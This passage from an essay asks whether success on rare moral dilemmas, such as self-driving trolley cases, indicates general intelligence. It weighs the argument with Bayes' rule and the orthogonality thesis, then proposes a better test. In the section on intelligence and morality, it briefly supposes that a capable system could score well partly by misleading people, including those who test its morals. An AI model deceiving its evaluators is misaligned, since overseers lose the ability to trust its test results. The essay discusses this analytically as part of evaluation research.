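Success with dilemmas isn't enough for general intelligence under any of these definitions, but failure can be stronger evidence against it. Morris and colleagues say that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't an AGI at a given level.

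### Problems with the premises

Premise 1 is doubtful for language models because cases that are rare on the road are common in the text these models learn from. Takemoto partly defends it on the grounds that developers are less likely to have trained their models specifically on the preferences the Moral Machine measures. But a model can learn the usual answers from ordinary text without anyone intending it to.

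Developers of self-driving cars can also make rare cases common in training, as Li and Okhrin did when they gave EthicAR extra practice on dangerous moments. A case that no system has encountered before may be new only in its details. For example, the Moral Machine could generate about 26 million dilemmas, but a formula with nine weights, one for each feature, would answer practically all of them, which Chollet would call local generalisation.

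Premise 2 doesn't account for fixed rules such as "brake and keep the lane", which gives an answer in every road dilemma, and usually a good one at town speeds. Legg and Hutter describe an environment so complex that the agent can't predict what it will see next, but where every action earns the maximum reward, so an agent that does nothing is as successful as any other. They conclude that a problem is difficult only if its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard, a dilemma on a crowded street can be an easy problem, because a simple rule may be a good solution.

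A car that always brakes has arguably ignored the dilemma instead of resolving it. A test that records only what the car does can't distinguish the two unless it includes cases where braking is wrong, such as when the car is on a railway crossing with a train coming.

Some dilemmas do require broad knowledge. A commenter replying to kraemahz joked that any choice between X and Y can be turned into a traffic problem by putting a barrier with two labelled gates in front of a fast car. If the labels named two treatments for a sick passenger, the car would need to know some medicine to choose well. But that would be a test of medical knowledge, which a written exam could test just as well.

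The argument also assumes that we can tell when a system has resolved a dilemma, which is difficult when people disagree about the answer. If a test accepted only one answer to the switch case, Thomson's result would have been different after she changed her mind, but nobody would conclude that her general intelligence had changed.

Judging by results doesn't solve this problem. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Each "yes" wins the note, so an intelligent player soon says "yes" every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even if it turns out badly. Similarly, a car that swerves without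 checking its surroundings and happens to miss everyone hasn't shown good judgement.

Premise 3 also needs more support, because a system may have good judgement in only one field. Waymo's cars, for example, carry the public and handle many unusual situations without being generally intelligent.

### Necessity, sufficiency and correlation

People who link dilemmas to general intelligence may have any of three claims in mind:

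- **Necessity:** only a generally intelligent system can handle rare dilemmas well.
- **Sufficiency:** passing a test of rare dilemmas is enough to show that a system is generally intelligent.
- **Correlation:** generally intelligent systems pass such tests more often than other systems do.

If only general intelligence could handle dilemmas well, then any system that handled them well would have it. But passing a test on dilemmas would show that a system has general intelligence only if it couldn't pass in some other way, such as by repeating standard answers.

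Some researchers in machine ethics make claims that sound as if ethical behaviour requires general intelligence. In separate contributions to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen says that a robot needs to be intelligent enough to make good, informed moral decisions, and Alan Winfield says that ethical behaviour requires an agent to represent itself and other agents and to predict the consequences of their actions. Both claims are plausible, but neither requirement amounts to general intelligence. The Munich trajectory planner predicts where its own car and other road users will go and what harm a collision would cause, yet it can only plan paths.

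The most plausible of the three claims is that handling rare dilemmas correlates with general intelligence. Takemoto found that larger language models agree more closely with Moral Machine users, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many AI abilities improve with the amount of computing used in training. But a correlation among language models may not hold for other machines. A planner that always brakes could do well on road dilemmas with no other abilities, just as a chess program can beat a far more intelligent grandmaster.

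### How much a pass should change the estimate

Even a weak correlation provides some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let *G* mean that a system is generally intelligent. After it passes a test, the probability of *G* is

$$P(G \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose that before the test there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is generally intelligent. General systems pass 90 per cent of the time, and narrow ones pass 80 per cent of the time because a simple rule usually works. A pass then raises the probability to

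$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.81} \approx 11\%$$

If narrow systems pass only 10 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 50 per cent. The table shows the result of a pass and a failure for several tests, each of which general systems pass 90 per cent of the time.

| Narrow systems that pass | Probability of *G* after a pass | Probability of *G* after a failure |
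|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 1% |

A pass is informative when narrow systems usually fail the test. Even if general systems passed the easiest test every time, instead of 90 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the probability only to 12 per cent. At the 90 per cent rate, a failure on that test is more informative than a pass because it halves the probability.

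Adding more cases helps only if they are different enough. Ten passes on the easiest test would raise the probability from 10 to about 27 per cent if the results were independent. But if braking solves all ten cases, a system that passes one by braking will pass the other nine the same way, so those nine add no evidence.

The starting probability that the car has general intelligence also matters. For a car built only to drive, 0.1 per cent seems generous. Passing a test that narrow systems pass only 10 per cent of the time would raise that to just 0.9 per cent.

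### Whether general intelligence brings good moral choices

These calculations assume that a generally intelligent system would usually pass, but such a system might work out the right thing to do and not do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent machine could use that skill only to make paperclips.

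Legg and Hutter's definition fits this thesis well because it does not specify a goal. An agent that learned quickly in every environment would learn to protect pedestrians or to hit them, depending on which was rewarded.

Some critics reply that a really intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. This argument depends on two disputed claims, that moral truths exist and that knowing them motivates. Bostrom had anticipated the objection and argued that, even if both claims are true of fully rational agents, a machine might be excellent at planning but lack whatever else full rationality involves.

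The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021. They accept that skill at finding means can serve any goal, but think that general intelligence also includes the ability to reflect on goals and question them. On their view, Bostrom's wider argument about dangerous AI uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense in one place and the general sense in another. Their objection is a good reason to use the word carefully, but an agent can reflect on its goals and still keep bad ones.

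People already show that general intelligence doesn't guarantee good moral choices, so the question about dilemmas doesn't depend on who is right about superintelligent machines. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the article by Poulsen and colleagues, notes that humans sometimes act against moral norms out of self-interest. He also argues that AI with human-level intelligence will need moral knowledge, since it will be able to have knowledge of any domain, including social relationships. That seems right, but fraudsters also know a great deal about what other people consider wrong, and they still deceive people.

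The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't rule out a correlation between the two. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for acceptable answers, which may make more capable models behave better on average. Morris and colleagues still warn that the order in which a system gains its abilities matters, because a system that learned advanced chemistry before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous.

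In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) present a Google DeepMind framework that measures what a system can do in ten areas. It leaves the system's propensities, such as how willing it is to take risks, to other tests. The framework includes deception among its social skills, though they note that it could be harmful. A system could therefore score higher partly because it is good at misleading people, including the people who test its morals.

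The result of a dilemma test is hard to interpret because a general system might fail it by having bad values, or by thinking about the case and rejecting the expected answer. Suppose that for these reasons general systems pass only 60 per cent of the time, while narrow systems trained to give the expected answer pass 80 per cent of the time. If the probability that a system is general was 10 per cent before the test, a pass would lower it to about 8 per cent.

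### Designing a more telling test

A better test would use cases that simple rules can't solve and check whether a system responds to the facts that matter. For example, a self-driving car is taking a passenger with a broken wrist to hospital when it comes to a fire hose lying across a narrow street. Driving over the hose could damage it and cut off the firefighters' water. The car can wait, drive on or ask a person for help. The test uses four versions of the scene:

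| Version | What the car can observe | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The hose is carrying water to a burning house | Wait |
| Irrelevant change | The same, but the hose is yellow instead of red | Wait |
| Relevant change | The fire is out, and a firefighter has disconnected the hose and is waving cars across | Drive on |
| Missing fact | Parked lorries hide both ends of the hose | Ask for help |

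The system has to get all four right to pass. A car that always waits gets only two right, and a car that chooses at random has about a 1 per cent chance of passing. The answers are much less controversial than those to Thomson's cases, so a failure is more likely to show a lack of understanding than a difference in values.

The system should have to notice, without being told, that the hose matters in a video of an ordinary street that also includes shop signs, parked cars and the passenger's conversation. Several models did worse than people at picking out the relevant details in new cases that Kilov and colleagues wrote.

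Researchers can use AI to produce many cases. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, one model wrote 4,532 short cases, and the researchers chose 1,000 covering a balanced range of moral concerns and social settings. Adding irrelevant details often changed how many features the tested models listed but not what the features meant, so a grader should compare meanings rather than count items. The test also needs relevant changes to catch a system that always gives the same answer.

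The cases must be new to the developers as well as to the system. The fire hose, for instance, would be useless in a real test once developers had read about it. Chollet notes that a programmer who knows the kind of puzzle in an intelligence test can write a general solution into a program, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s for geometric analogies. The programmer has then passed the test, and the program has only carried out his solution. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private and having an independent group check the results. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", to which people keep adding new tasks.

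If a system answers in words, testers could also question it about each step of its argument. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses this method because a model that only imitates reasoning should struggle to defend individual steps. Such questioning is a useful addition for chatbots, but it shouldn't replace the four versions of the scene, because a fluent model may defend a bad decision well.

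A car also has to act in time. Burnell and colleagues use self-driving as their example of a task where a correct response is of little use if it comes too late. But Chollet warns against including fast reactions in a test of intelligence, because they give machines an advantage unrelated to intelligence. Both points are right, so testers should run each scene with a time limit to see whether the system is fit to drive, and without one to learn more about its understanding.

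Help from people makes a system harder to score. Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate a system together with its built-in tools, and give the same tools to the people they compare it with. That makes sense for a map or a calculator, but if a remote assistant looks at the hose and tells the car what to do, the result measures the assistant's ability more than the car's. The car should get credit for asking for help when it lacks a fact, and testers should stop scoring before the answer arrives.

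Before trusting the test, researchers should try it on systems they know to be narrow, such as a planner that always brakes and a small model trained on thousands of old dilemmas. This would help them estimate how often narrow systems pass, the number that matters most in Bayes' rule. If narrow systems pass often, the cases are too easy or too familiar.

Even a very good score on rare dilemmas would show only that a system has broad practical and moral judgement. Supporting a claim about general intelligence would also require tests of many other abilities, such as learning a new skill and remembering it the next day. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems in every area with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

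Those adults are becoming hard to find online. *A Scalable Approach* cites a study in which AI helped produce up to 45 per cent of the answers to a survey. Researchers who want to know how people handle the fire hose may have to test them in a driving simulator.
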